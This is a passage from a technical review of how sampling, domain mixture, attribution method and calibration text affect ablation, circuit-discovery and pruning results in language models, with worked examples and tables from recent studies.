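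An edge's effect also varies a lot from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean, so averaging over 100 prompts leaves a standard error of about 5% of the mean. For the gradient-based estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the same precision would take more than 400 prompts.

The choice of method can change a circuit even more than the sample does. On the year task, two settings of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The circuits shared only three edges, yet their answers differed from the full model's on 20% and 19% of prompts. More than one circuit can therefore reproduce a model's answers fairly well.

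Part of the variation comes from how EAP-IG calculates its scores. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, released in June 2026, propose a replacement called CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching). Both methods move the input from a corrupted prompt to the original in $K$ small steps. Let $a_k$ be an activation on an edge at step $k$, and $g_k$ the sensitivity of the output to that activation. The scores are

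$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the output's average sensitivity to it, while CEAP multiplies each small change by the sensitivity at that step and adds the results. In a constructed two-step example, the activation on one edge rises by 1 in the first step, where the sensitivity is 3, and does not change in the second, where the sensitivity is 1. This changes the output by 3, which matches CEAP's score, but EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 2. The activation on another edge rises by 0.5 in each step with a constant sensitivity of 2.5, and both methods give it 2.5. EAP-IG therefore ranks the two edges in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that, when the output is the sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks them correctly and EAP-IG sometimes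 does not.

The stability test compared the circuits found on four subsets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, for two GPT-2 and two Pythia models on the same three tasks. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped with one another about as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more, and reproduced the models' behaviour about as well. Since four circuits give only six pairwise comparisons, which are not independent, small differences between the methods in any one case mean little.

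CEAP does not solve the problem of rephrasing. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap. Averaging over more prompts cannot remove this variation, because the average depends on the proportion of prompts that use each template. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb task, which may be one reason their circuits seemed much less sensitive to wording. They also compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which would hide differences between individual prompts.

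Some apparent instability comes from the measure used to score circuits. Wu and colleagues score a circuit on each prompt by the difference between its effect and the full model's, divided by the full model's effect. On one prompt the score rose from 0.27 to around 80 as the circuit grew. Extreme scores mostly occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero. Any ablation result given as a fraction of a small effect can become extreme in the same way.

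### Consistency without specificity

Even a circuit that hardly changes from sample to sample may reveal little about the task. Li and Subramani took the highest-scoring 10% of units as the circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of these circuits, and ablated it on 200 other examples. They did this for six tasks and five models.

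When EAP-IG was applied to heads and whole MLPs, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But ablating it lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. When the units were individual neurons, the recurring neurons covered a median of only 3.9% of each example's circuit, but ablating them lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's neurons.

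The high consistency of heads and MLPs seems to come largely from components that every task uses. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. A bootstrap over prompts would repeatedly select these components, so a high Jaccard index is not enough to show that a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani also found that EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average index of 0.56, while circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and another attribution method had an index of only 0.23.

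### Can removing heads improve a model?

When ablating a component seems to improve a model, the improvement may be noise. Training adjusted every component to reduce the loss, and a search over hundreds of heads will always turn up a few that seem harmful. It is reasonable to suspect noise when the improvement is a tiny drop in loss on text similar to the training data. There is less reason to suspect noise when the improvement is on a single task, because training minimises the average loss over many kinds of text, and a component can lower that average while raising the loss on one kind.

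Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, prove that removing a useful head can improve performance on one task in a small attention model with three heads. The model learns two tasks that share an input feature. Task A requires a weight of 0 on the feature and task B a weight of $a$, so joint training settles on $a/2$ and both tasks have a squared error of $a^2/4$. Starting from small random weights, training concentrates each feature in one head. With probability 4/9, the head with the shared feature has neither of the two features that only one task needs. Removing that head cuts the error on task A to almost zero and raises the error on task B to about $a^2$. The average error doubles, so the head was useful, but someone who tested only task A would correctly find that removing it helps on that task. The proof uses exact averages, so sampling noise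 does not cause this result.

They also searched for such heads in three language models of about 3 billion parameters. They zeroed each head separately on a discovery set and kept the ten whose zeroing gave the highest accuracy. They then tried all 175 sets of one to three of these heads and tested the best set on other items. The discovery sets had 2,000 items each, except the one for the programming task MBPP, which had 374.

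A search over 576 heads needs held-out items. If zeroing a head changed 5% of the 2,000 answers at random (a hypothetical figure), the standard error of the change in accuracy would be 0.5 percentage points. Even if no head had a real effect, zeroing the best-scoring one would appear to raise accuracy by about 1.5 points.

On held-out items, accuracy rose in all 12 cases. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.40% to 83.50% on 1,000 problems. The paired standard error depends on how many individual answers changed, and the accuracies give only an upper limit on that number. SmolLM3 got 296 problems wrong before the ablation and 165 after it, so at most 461 answers changed. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, the net gain would have a standard deviation of at most √461, or 21.5 problems. The actual gain of 131 problems is at least 6.1 standard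 deviations.

The table shows each gain in percentage points, followed by the smallest number of standard deviations it could represent, calculated the same way for every case.

| Task and test items | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (1,000) | +13.10 (6.1) | +1.40 (1.0) | +6.30 (2.6) |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions (3,270) | +2.35 (2.4) | +2.14 (2.0) | +2.54 (2.3) |
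| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (10,042) | +1.29 (1.9) | +1.63 (2.4) | +2.14 (2.9) |
| MBPP, programming (500) | +1.60 (0.4) | +1.80 (0.5) | +5.20 (1.2) |

Seven of the 12 gains are significant even in this worst case, and the true ratios are probably much higher because the intact and ablated models are likely to share many mistakes. The smaller programming gains could still be noise. SmolLM3 solved only eight more of the 500 problems, a gain that is significant under an exact sign test only if no more than 12 results changed.

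These results rule out selection bias as the explanation for the rise in arithmetic accuracy, but they do not show what the heads do. Nguyen and colleagues compare each ablated model with the intact one. Ablating random sets of heads as well, such as the 120 layer-matched sets that Li and colleagues drew in each run, would show whether the gain depends on these particular heads. Ablation might also raise the score just by changing the format of answers that the intact model already gets right, so that the scorer accepts them more often.

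It is also unclear, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, how much the choice of heads depends on the discovery sample. Repeating the search on several discovery sets would answer that. The arithmetic problems for discovery and testing came from one collection, so the gain might not extend to problems written differently. Their theory also predicts that removing the "harmful" arithmetic heads makes the model worse at other tasks, which one could test by running the model without those heads on the other three tasks.

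## Effects that differ between prose, code and mathematics

A head that makes a model worse at arithmetic may still help it with other text. The average effect of ablating that head therefore depends on how much of each kind of text the evaluation corpus contains. This dependence would remain even with unlimited text and no rounding error.

### Changing the mixture can reverse the sign

If $w_k$ is the share of a corpus's tokens that come from domain $k$, and $\Delta_k$ is the average effect in that domain, the effect on the whole corpus is

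$$\Delta_{\text{mix}} = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The table applies this to a constructed component that helps in prose and mathematics and hurts in code.

| | Prose | Code | Mathematics | Effect on the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in nats per token | +0.004 | −0.006 | +0.001 | |
| Token shares in corpus A | 80% | 15% | 5% | +0.0024 |
| Token shares in corpus B | 30% | 60% | 10% | −0.0023 |

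The component would appear to help on corpus A and hurt on corpus B. If mathematics stays at 5% of the tokens, the sign of the measured effect changes when code reaches 38.5%. Near that point the component would appear to have no effect, and a larger sample of the same mixture would only make the near-zero estimate more precise.

The formula also works within a single text if $k$ stands for a kind of token. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reports an ablation that raises the loss by 0.0117 nats on average. The loss rises by 0.028 nats on numbers, 0.016 on tokens that begin a word and 0.002 on punctuation, but falls by 0.006 on tokens that continue a word. On a hypothetical page of code with 5% numbers, 10% word beginnings, 35% punctuation and 50% continuations, the same four effects would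 give an average rise of only 0.0007 nats. In practice the effects would probably change too, since predicting a comma in a list of function arguments is a different task from predicting one in a sentence.

### What differs between domains

Repetition is probably the clearest case. When GPT-2 reads a block of random tokens a second time, its loss is 12.40 nats lower than the first time. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that replacing the outputs of five induction heads with their means removes 60.8% of this gain, or about 7.5 nats. On ordinary text from the Pile, the same ablation raises the loss by only about 0.09 nats. Real code is much less repetitive than a duplicated block, but programmers repeat import lines, function calls and variable names exactly, where a novelist would often use a pronoun or rephrase.

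A copied variable name usually takes several tokens. The first can be hard to predict, because the programmer could have used any of a dozen variables, but the rest are nearly certain if the model can copy them from earlier in the text. Ablating a copying head can make those later tokens uncertain again, unless other heads also copy the name.

Brackets and indentation follow strict rules. A component that tracks open brackets is often useful in code and typeset formulas but rarely in fiction. The predictability of digits also varies. Only one number correctly completes "347 + 586 =", and the model can compute it, but it can often only guess the digits of a price in a news story. A component that helps with addition can lower the loss on the sum but not on the price.

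Tokenizers differ in how many tokens they use for indentation and numbers. GPT-2's tokenizer usually spends a separate token on each space of indentation, whereas Pythia's has single tokens for runs of spaces. Some tokenizers split numbers into single digits and others into groups of up to three. Whitespace and digits can therefore make up very different shares of the same file's tokens for two models.

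Documents also differ in length. If the prose sample consists of long articles and the code sample of short exercises, a component that matters mainly late in a document will appear to be specific to prose. In code, a closing bracket may depend on an opening one several hundred tokens earlier, and cutting the file into short windows hides that dependence.

Prose, code and mathematics differ in how many of their tokens are easy to predict. If an ablation lowers the correct token's logit by a small amount $\delta$ and leaves the other logits unchanged, the loss rises by approximately $(1-p)\,\delta$, where $p$ is the probability of that token in the intact model. With $\delta = 0.1$, the rise is 0.07 nats when $p$ is 0.3 and 0.001 nats when $p$ is 0.99. The same reduction in the logit can therefore raise the average loss much less in a text with many predictable tokens.

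All of these features change at once when a researcher switches from Wikipedia to Python. If an ablation has different effects on the two corpora, something about the text matters, but finding out what requires further comparisons, such as between tokens with the same intact loss and position.

### Loss per token and loss per byte

Tokens cover different amounts of text in different domains, so comparisons between domains depend on whether effects are measured per token or per byte. Dividing an effect in nats per token by the average number of bytes per token gives the effect in nats per byte.

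Suppose a token covers 4 bytes in prose and 2 in code, and an ablation raises the loss by 0.004 nats per token in prose and 0.003 in code. The component matters more in prose when the effect is measured per token, but more in code when it is measured per byte, because the increases are then 0.0010 nats in prose and 0.0015 in code.

For a fixed text, the effects per token and per byte have the same sign, because they divide the same total change by different positive numbers. For a mixture, the sign can still come out wrong if someone weights effects per token by shares of bytes. Suppose a corpus is 70% prose and 30% code by bytes, with the earlier effects of +0.004 nats per token in prose and −0.006 in code. Weighting by bytes gives +0.0010. But 1,000 bytes of this corpus contain 175 tokens of prose and 150 of code, so the total change is +0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 nats over 325 tokens, or about −0.0006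 per token.

Loss per token measures how much an ablation harms the average prediction, while loss per byte measures how much harder the text as a whole becomes to predict. Loss per byte is better for comparing models with different tokenizers, but it is not neutral between languages, because most Chinese characters take three bytes in UTF-8 and English letters take one.

### Balogh's cross-corpus test

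Balogh found the sign changes between two sets of Wikipedia articles after replacing the layer-12 MLP of GPT-2 Medium with a linear map, in a test that also covered fiction. Balogh marked 221 token types as needing the MLP because each occurred at least ten times in the first set and lost more than 0.05 nats on average. The table shows the results for the same types in other Wikipedia articles and in LAMBADA, a collection of fiction passages.

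| Second corpus | Types found again | Still above 0.05 nats | Changed sign | Correlation with the first sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other Wikipedia articles | 149 | 47 (31.5%) | 40 (26.8%) | 0.041 |
| Fiction | 100 | 22 (22.0%) | not given | −0.062 |

Balogh concludes that whether the MLP is needed depends on context, not on the token. The practical part of this conclusion is convincing, since a list of tokens that predicts this need so poorly would be useless for deciding when to skip an MLP.

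The test provides much less evidence about domains. The correlation is close to zero even between two sets of Wikipedia articles, so changing the domain cannot have removed it. The two correlations, computed over 149 and 100 token types, have standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.10, and they differ by less than one standard error.

Small counts could produce most of this instability. The linear map raises the loss by at least 0.45 nats on 5% of tokens. A type that occurs ten times has a 40% chance of including at least one such token, and one is enough to add at least 0.045 nats to the type's average, which almost puts the type on the list. In other articles, the same type may have no such token.

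Similar figures would arise even if there were no real differences. Suppose every token type has the same true effect of +0.02 nats in every corpus, and each sample contains ten independent occurrences of each type, with effects normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats. Of the types that pass the threshold in the first sample, about 32% would pass it again in the second and 38% would change sign. The expected correlation would be zero.

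Splitting the first corpus in half by article would show how much of the instability is noise. If the averages from the two halves correlate at only 0.05, a low correlation with fiction would be almost no evidence of a domain difference. If they correlate at 0.8, a correlation near zero with fiction would be good evidence of one.

Another of Balogh's experiments provides better evidence. Replacing four MLPs with linear maps raised perplexity by 17.9% on Wikipedia and 36.7% on LAMBADA, or 0.16 and 0.31 nats. The maps were fitted to Wikipedia text, which may explain part of the gap. After 2,000 steps of further training on Wikipedia, perplexity was 10.2% below the original model's on Wikipedia and 38.6% above it on LAMBADA. Balogh attributes the harm on LAMBADA's fiction to this training, but nearly all of the increase was present before the training began. The increase fell to 23.7% after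 200 steps and then rose again, so specialisation in Wikipedia probably explains why the damage lasted, though not how it started.

### Heads and neurons chosen for mathematics or code

Ablations aimed at a particular skill produce much larger contrasts. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that a model needs for one task. They zeroed random groups of heads, measured accuracy each time and fitted a regression to attribute the drops to individual heads. This needs far fewer runs than testing heads one at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they used 100 groups and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

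Zeroing the five selected heads lowered accuracy on the full GSM8K set by 40.6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 6.8 across three runs. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points, so the choice of heads mattered. Replacing the selected heads with their means instead of zeros still lowered it by 36.3 points. For code, ablating the five heads selected on one set of programming problems lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on that set and 15.9 on another.

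The loss on general benchmarks was small partly because of how the heads were selected. Bair and colleagues excluded "universal" heads, which affect many tasks, from their lists. Zeroing one of these in the same model lowered mathematics scores by 81 points, code by 63 and the general benchmarks by 38. The study is good evidence that specialised heads exist, but it doesn't show that the average head is specialised.

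Task format is another possible explanation, because GSM8K requires a written solution while the general benchmarks are multiple-choice. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied six models in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks, and scored every neuron by the size of its contribution. The top-scoring neurons for written and multiple-choice tasks on the same subject overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples of the same format. However, format cannot fully explain the result for the five mathematics heads, because Bair and colleagues also tested them on a multiple-choice arithmetic benchmark, where accuracy fell by 60.2 points.

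Zhou and colleagues also found that the top neurons differed clearly by subject. The top 6.25% overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples from the same domain, but by only 15% to 24% between domains. Zeroing the code neurons almost eliminated the models' ability to solve programming problems, and zeroing a set of mathematics neurons did the same for GSM8K problems.

Studies that remove whole layers show a similar pattern. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), removing a critical layer cut mathematics accuracy by 60% to 80%, while the largest drops in factual recall were 10% to 30%. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing certain single layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and code but left summaries of news articles largely unaffected. The layers that caused these drops varied between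 models and tasks. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), the contributions of small networks in the early layers correlated highly across arithmetic, language and factual tasks, but in later layers they correlated highly only within a domain.

These results are all hard to convert into nats. A written solution fails if any step fails, so a small change in loss can produce a large change in accuracy. Suppose a hypothetical solution of 120 tokens contains eight decisive tokens, and an ablation lowers the probability of getting each one right from 0.97 to 0.90. The chance of a correct solution falls from 78% to 43%, while the total loss rises by 0.6 nats, or only 0.005 nats per token.

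### Comparing loss directly

No published ablation study seems to have measured the loss from removing one component in prose, code and mathematics together, with an uncertainty interval for each. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) come closest in *Decodable But Not Detachable*. They tested three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four kinds of text: English Wikipedia, short programming problems, Spanish and Chinese. For each kind, they zeroed the 2% of MLP neurons whose activity was most concentrated in it and measured the loss on all four. They then subtracted the loss measured after zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

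| Model | Own text (nats) | Other texts (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | +3.37 | +0.006 |

The models ran in bf16 on about 49,000 tokens per domain, but these differences are far too large to come from rounding or sampling error. The selection method partly explains the near-zero effects on other texts. It selects neurons that are relatively quiet in the other domains, and zeroing a neuron that is already close to zero changes little.

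The two averages are negative because zeroing the selected neurons raised the loss on other texts less than zeroing random ones did, so they are not sign reversals either. If the random mask raised the loss by 0.1 nats, a net effect of −0.06 would still mean that zeroing the selected neurons raised the loss 0.04 nats above the intact model's.

For mathematics, Armstrong and colleagues report accuracy on 150 GSM8K problems instead of loss. Zeroing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than the random mask did in all three models, although the problems are written in English. Zeroing the English neurons lowered accuracy by 13 points in one model and made little difference in the other two. A neuron's label therefore may not predict which tasks are harmed by removing it. The smaller differences are unreliable, since the random mask appeared to raise Qwen's accuracy by 5 points.

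There is strong evidence that ablation effects differ in size between prose, code and mathematics, but only weak evidence that removing a single component raises the loss in one domain and lowers it in another. The best candidates for such a reversal come from other kinds of measurement.

Bair and colleagues found a head in Qwen-2.5-7B whose removal lowered mathematics and code scores by more than 40 points each and raised the average score for swearing and rhyming by 21. But the swearing test counts swear words in the answers to 12 prompts, and removing heads of this type often makes a model repeat itself, so repetition alone could have raised the count. Nguyen and colleagues did not test their "harmful" arithmetic heads on other tasks. Adler and colleagues report that the effect on loss changes sign between kinds of token, though not between domains.

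The sign of an effect can also change when the task changes but the domain does not. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, gave a medically fine-tuned Llama model two tasks on hospital notes. One attention head was among the most useful for choosing the correct definition of a medical term. When the model had to decide whether a word was jargon, the same head pushed it to answer yes too often. Accuracy on this second task rose from 53.1% to 56.1% after a reweighting that reduced the head's direct contribution to about zero and also changed other components. Two benchmarks from different domains nearly always differ in task as well, so a reversal between them would not by itself show that the domain is responsible.

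### When a domain difference is an error

A difference between domains is a result rather than a confound when the claim names the domain. For example, "Ablating this head raises the loss by 0.004 nats on English Wikipedia" can be true whatever effect the ablation has on code. A Wikipedia sample cannot support the claim "This head helps the model", because that claim is about text in general.

*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) makes general claims about layers from a narrow sample of text. The experiment replaced the weights of each layer in a 135-million-parameter model with the average of its neighbours' weights, and measured the change in perplexity on ten English sentences. It then classified layers as "redundant", "critical" or, if perplexity fell, "anti-layers". The sentences were all factual, definitional or descriptive prose, so a layer classified as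 redundant could still be essential for other tasks, such as closing brackets.

A claim that an effect differs between domains requires a test of the difference itself. Suppose an ablation raises the loss by 0.004 nats in prose, with a standard error of 0.0015, and by 0.001 nats in code, with a standard error of 0.002. The effect is significant in prose but not in code, yet the difference between the two is not significant. The two samples share no documents, so the difference of 0.003 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.0015^2 + 0.002^2}$, or 0.0025, and is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. A claim that the effect reverses requires a clearly positive effect in one domain and a clearly negative effect in the other, not just a significant difference.

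Even on a broad mixture such as the Pile, the measured effect depends on the proportions of each domain that the makers of the corpus chose. Reporting the effect and its standard error separately for each domain is more useful. Readers can then average the effects using weights $w_k$ that match the text they care about. If the domain samples are independent, the standard error of this weighted average is $\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\text{SE}_k^2}$.

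## The text used to compute replacement values and pruning scores

Many ablations use a calibration text before the measurement begins, in addition to the evaluation text. Mean ablation uses it to compute the mean, and a linear substitute like Balogh's uses it as the source of examples for fitting the map. Pruning, which permanently removes parts of a model to make it smaller, usually uses it to compute the scores that determine what to remove. Changing the calibration text can therefore change the measured effect, even if the component and the evaluation text stay the same.

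### When the mean comes from a different kind of text

Suppose, as a constructed example, that a component outputs a single number. In prose the number is 1 or 3, equally often, and in code it is 5 or 7. Replacing the component's output with a fixed value $a$ raises the loss by 0.001 nats times the squared distance between $a$ and the original number.

| Replacement value | Effect in prose (nats) | Effect in code (nats) |
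|---|---|---|
| Prose mean, 2 | +0.001 | +0.017 |
| Code mean, 6 | +0.017 | +0.001 |
| Mean of both, 4 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| Zero | +0.005 | +0.037 |

Someone who computed the mean on prose and used it everywhere would conclude that the component matters 17 times as much in code. When each text supplies its own mean, the two effects are equal. If $A$ is the component's usual output on the evaluation text, the average squared distance has two parts:

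$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-A)^2\right] = \text{Var}(A) + \left(a-\mathbb{E}[A]\right)^2$$

The variance is 1 in both texts and reflects the information the component carries about its input. The other term is the mismatch between the replacement value and the component's mean on the text being tested. When the prose mean is the replacement value on code, this term is 16, which is 16/17 of the measured effect.

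Zero ablation needs no calibration text, but it still has the mismatch because zero is even further from the component's usual output in code. Replacing the output with its mean over both texts gives +0.005 in each. This is also a reasonable measurement, but it measures something slightly different because it also removes the component's signal about whether the text is prose or code.

A longer calibration text does not help much, because a mean computed from $n$ independent tokens adds only $\text{Var}(A)/n$ to the expected squared distance. With 100 tokens of prose, that term is already down to 0.01, and more prose would leave the mismatch in code at 16.

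The example assumes that the component's usual output gives the lowest loss. If the usual output is harmful on some text, a mismatched replacement can lower the loss there, and the component will look more harmful than it would with a matched mean.

### Zero and mean ablation of the same heads

In a real model, changing only the replacement value can turn an apparent null result into a clear effect. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied attention heads that respond to the task demonstrated in a prompt. Each prompt contains four pairs of digits, each pair labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and a fifth pair for the model to label. Some heads, called "writers", support the correct label, while others, called "cancellers", work against it.

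Wang measures how strongly the model favours the correct label:

$$R = \ln p(\text{correct label}) - \ln p(\text{other label})$$

The effect of an ablation is the shift in average $R$ from the intact model to the ablated model. A negative shift means that the heads help, whereas a loss difference is positive when they help. The table shows the shifts for Pythia-410M on one family of rules, with 500 prompts and 95% intervals for the combined group.

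| Heads removed | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 writers | −0.248 | −0.343 |
| 6 cancellers | +0.288 | +0.290 |
| All 14 | +0.002 (−0.068 to +0.071) | −0.172 (−0.266 to −0.077) |

The 14 heads together seem to make no difference under zero ablation but clearly help under mean ablation. The models ran in fp32 and both ablation methods used the same prompts, so neither 16-bit rounding nor a change of sample explains the gap.

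However, the value of +0.002 is partly due to chance. On five other samples of 500 prompts, the combined shift was between −0.052 and −0.073. Wang does not name the ablation operator used for these samples, but the results for the separate groups match those from zero ablation. The combined effect under zero ablation is therefore probably small and negative, and much smaller in magnitude than −0.172.

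$-R$ is not a loss, because an ablation that halves the probability of both labels leaves $R$ unchanged but raises the loss on the correct label by 0.69 nats. If the two labels start out equally likely and nothing else has any probability, a shift of −0.172 in $R$ raises the loss by about 0.09 nats.

Across three models and two families of rules, Wang found that the combined shift was larger under mean ablation in three cases and smaller in the other three. These results do not support a general rule that mean ablation is the gentler operator, as it is often described.

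In Pythia-1B, on rules about divisibility, zeroing the writers cut accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, while replacing them with their means raised it to 63.4%. The average $R$ fell both times. Unbalanced labels may explain the rise in accuracy. If the prompts use every rule and digit pair equally often, 71% of the answers have the same label, so a replacement that simply pushes the model towards that label would raise accuracy.

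Wang computed the means on the same task used to test the heads. The comparison shows that the replacement value matters, but it doesn't show how much a mean from a different corpus would change the result.

### Pruning for one ability at the expense of another

Pruning is a large ablation that uses data to choose what to remove. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, compared 15 calibration texts, using 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from each. They pruned individual weights with two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT. Wanda uses the calibration text only to choose which weights to set to zero. SparseGPT also uses it to adjust the remaining weights to compensate for those removed.

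The table shows LLaMA-3.1-8B's scores after SparseGPT removed 60% of its weights, as percentages of the intact model's scores. C4 is a large collection of web pages, and MetaMath is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
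| Equal mixture of four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

With C4 as the calibration text, the pruned model could hardly write a working program. With the mixture, it kept about half of its programming score. Removing the code from the mixture cut that score from 52.3 to 19.9 but lowered the mathematics score by only 1.6 points. This is good evidence that including code in the calibration text kept the weights needed for programming from being pruned.

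Of the 15 texts, those with higher perplexity under the intact model tended to preserve general ability better, but mathematics or code worse. With 40% of the weights removed by Wanda, the rank correlation of perplexity was +0.71 with general ability and −0.53 with mathematics. With the same share removed by SparseGPT, it was +0.55 with general ability and −0.59 with code.

This trade-off is less certain than the result of the mixture experiment. Xu and colleagues tested 48 correlations, and none of these four was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The strongest had a *p*-value of 0.003, above its threshold of 0.0021. Perplexity may also matter less than subject, because most of the mathematics and code texts have low perplexity.

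An average can hide such a trade-off almost completely. Under Wanda at 60% sparsity, four calibration texts gave averages between 34.0 and 34.9, but their scores differed by up to 7.2 points on general tasks, 7.1 on code and 5.7 on mathematics. The choice of text therefore affected which abilities survived pruning.

### Why an earlier study found only modest differences

Williams and Aletras compared six calibration texts in 2024 and found that the choice of text changed average accuracy only modestly. According to Xu and colleagues, that comparison tested models with at most half of their weights removed on common-sense benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

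The newer results agree with this finding on similar tests. At 40% sparsity, common-sense scores across seven calibration texts varied by at most 1.0 point for Wanda and 2.3 points for SparseGPT. On mathematics, the same pruned models differed by 9.1 points for Wanda and 21.2 points for SparseGPT. The earlier conclusion therefore seems right for the abilities it covered, and the calibration text matters less to someone who needs only those abilities.

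The choice of calibration text also matters more with heavier pruning. With SparseGPT, the mixture's lead over C4 in the four-way average grew from 4.6 points at 30% sparsity to 18.8 at 60%. But sparsity alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since common-sense accuracy differed by only 2.9 points across four calibration strategies even at 60% sparsity.

### WikiText-2, PTB and C4

Perplexity allows a more direct comparison with other ablation effects. In *GRASPrune*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a method that removes MLP channels and groups of attention heads. It learns a score for each unit by gradient descent on the calibration text, while the model's weights stay fixed. They learned the scores separately on WikiText-2, C4 and PTB (Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text), removed about 20% of the parameters of LLaMA-2-7B each time, and evaluated every pruned model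 on all three corpora.

The table converts their perplexities into changes in loss relative to the intact model.

| Calibration text | WikiText-2 (nats) | PTB (nats) | C4 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | +0.23 | +0.86 | +0.46 |
| PTB | +0.84 | −0.81 | +0.58 |
| C4 | +0.45 | +0.48 | +0.25 |

Whether removing units raises or lowers perplexity on PTB depends on the calibration text. Removing units chosen using WikiText-2 raises it from 27.0 to 63.8, while removing units chosen using PTB lowers it to 12.0. Removing the PTB-chosen units raises the loss on both other texts, so those units are not harmful in general.

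The improvement is probably adaptation to PTB. The version of PTB that researchers normally use has lower-case text and placeholders for numbers and rare words, which a model trained on ordinary text predicts badly. Learning which units to remove can adjust the model to this format without changing any weights.

Wang and colleagues also tested how the calibration text affects results once the units to remove have been chosen. GRASPrune can multiply the output of each remaining unit by a fitted factor to compensate for the removed ones. With the same units removed, PTB perplexity was 48.2 when these factors were fitted on WikiText-2 and 14.9 when they were fitted on PTB, compared with 27.0 for the intact model. The fitted factors alone can therefore determine whether pruning raises or lowers perplexity.

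The program appears to have rounded the mean losses to bf16, since 11 of the 12 perplexities behind the table are exponentials of numbers that bf16 can represent. For instance, 6.94 is $e^{1.9375}$. Elsewhere in the results, two pruned models of different sizes have the same perplexity, 12.1824, which is $e^{2.5}$. The rounding could shift an entry in the table by at most about 0.02 nats, which is too little to matter for effects this large.

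### Sampling noise in the calibration text

Two calibration texts can lead to different choices because each is a limited sample. Drawing a second sample from the same corpus can separate this effect from a difference between corpora. *GPrune-LLM* (Liu, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) used this method for rankings of MLP neurons by importance. The median rank correlation was 0.98 between two samples of one corpus, but only 0.62 between WikiText-2 and PTB.

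If the importance scores followed a joint normal distribution, 94% of the neurons in the top half would stay there after resampling the same corpus, and 72% would after switching corpora. Most of the disagreement between WikiText-2 and PTB therefore comes from differences between the texts, so a larger sample of either would not remove it.

Pooling the two corpora did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B to half its size using three scoring methods. With the pooled text, average accuracy on seven common-sense benchmarks was 0.3, 0.8 and 3.7 points lower than with WikiText-2 alone. The largest drop is well beyond the variation between runs of about a point.

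This seems to conflict with the success of Xu and colleagues' mixture, but that mixture contained examples of every ability they tested. On benchmarks unrelated to the calibration data, it also did better than each of the individual texts they compared. Adding newspaper text to Wikipedia gives a pruning method little extra information about common-sense questions. A mixture seems to help when it covers the model's intended uses, and more variety is not automatically better.

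### Crossing calibration and evaluation texts

Pairing every calibration text with every evaluation text, as in the GRASPrune table, separates the two roles of a corpus. Let $\Delta_{AB}$ be the ablation effect with calibration text $A$ and evaluation text $B$. Each row comes from one ablated model, so differences along it come from the evaluation text. Differences within a column, where the evaluation text is fixed, come from the calibration text.

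Many studies report only results in which the calibration and evaluation texts come from the same corpus. When such a study compares two corpora, both texts change at once, so a difference in results could come from either.

The average cost of a mismatch between two texts is

$$M_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{AB}+\Delta_{BA}-\Delta_{AA}-\Delta_{BB}\right)$$

The intact model's loss on each text is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. A text that is harder to predict does not increase $M_{AB}$ for that reason alone.

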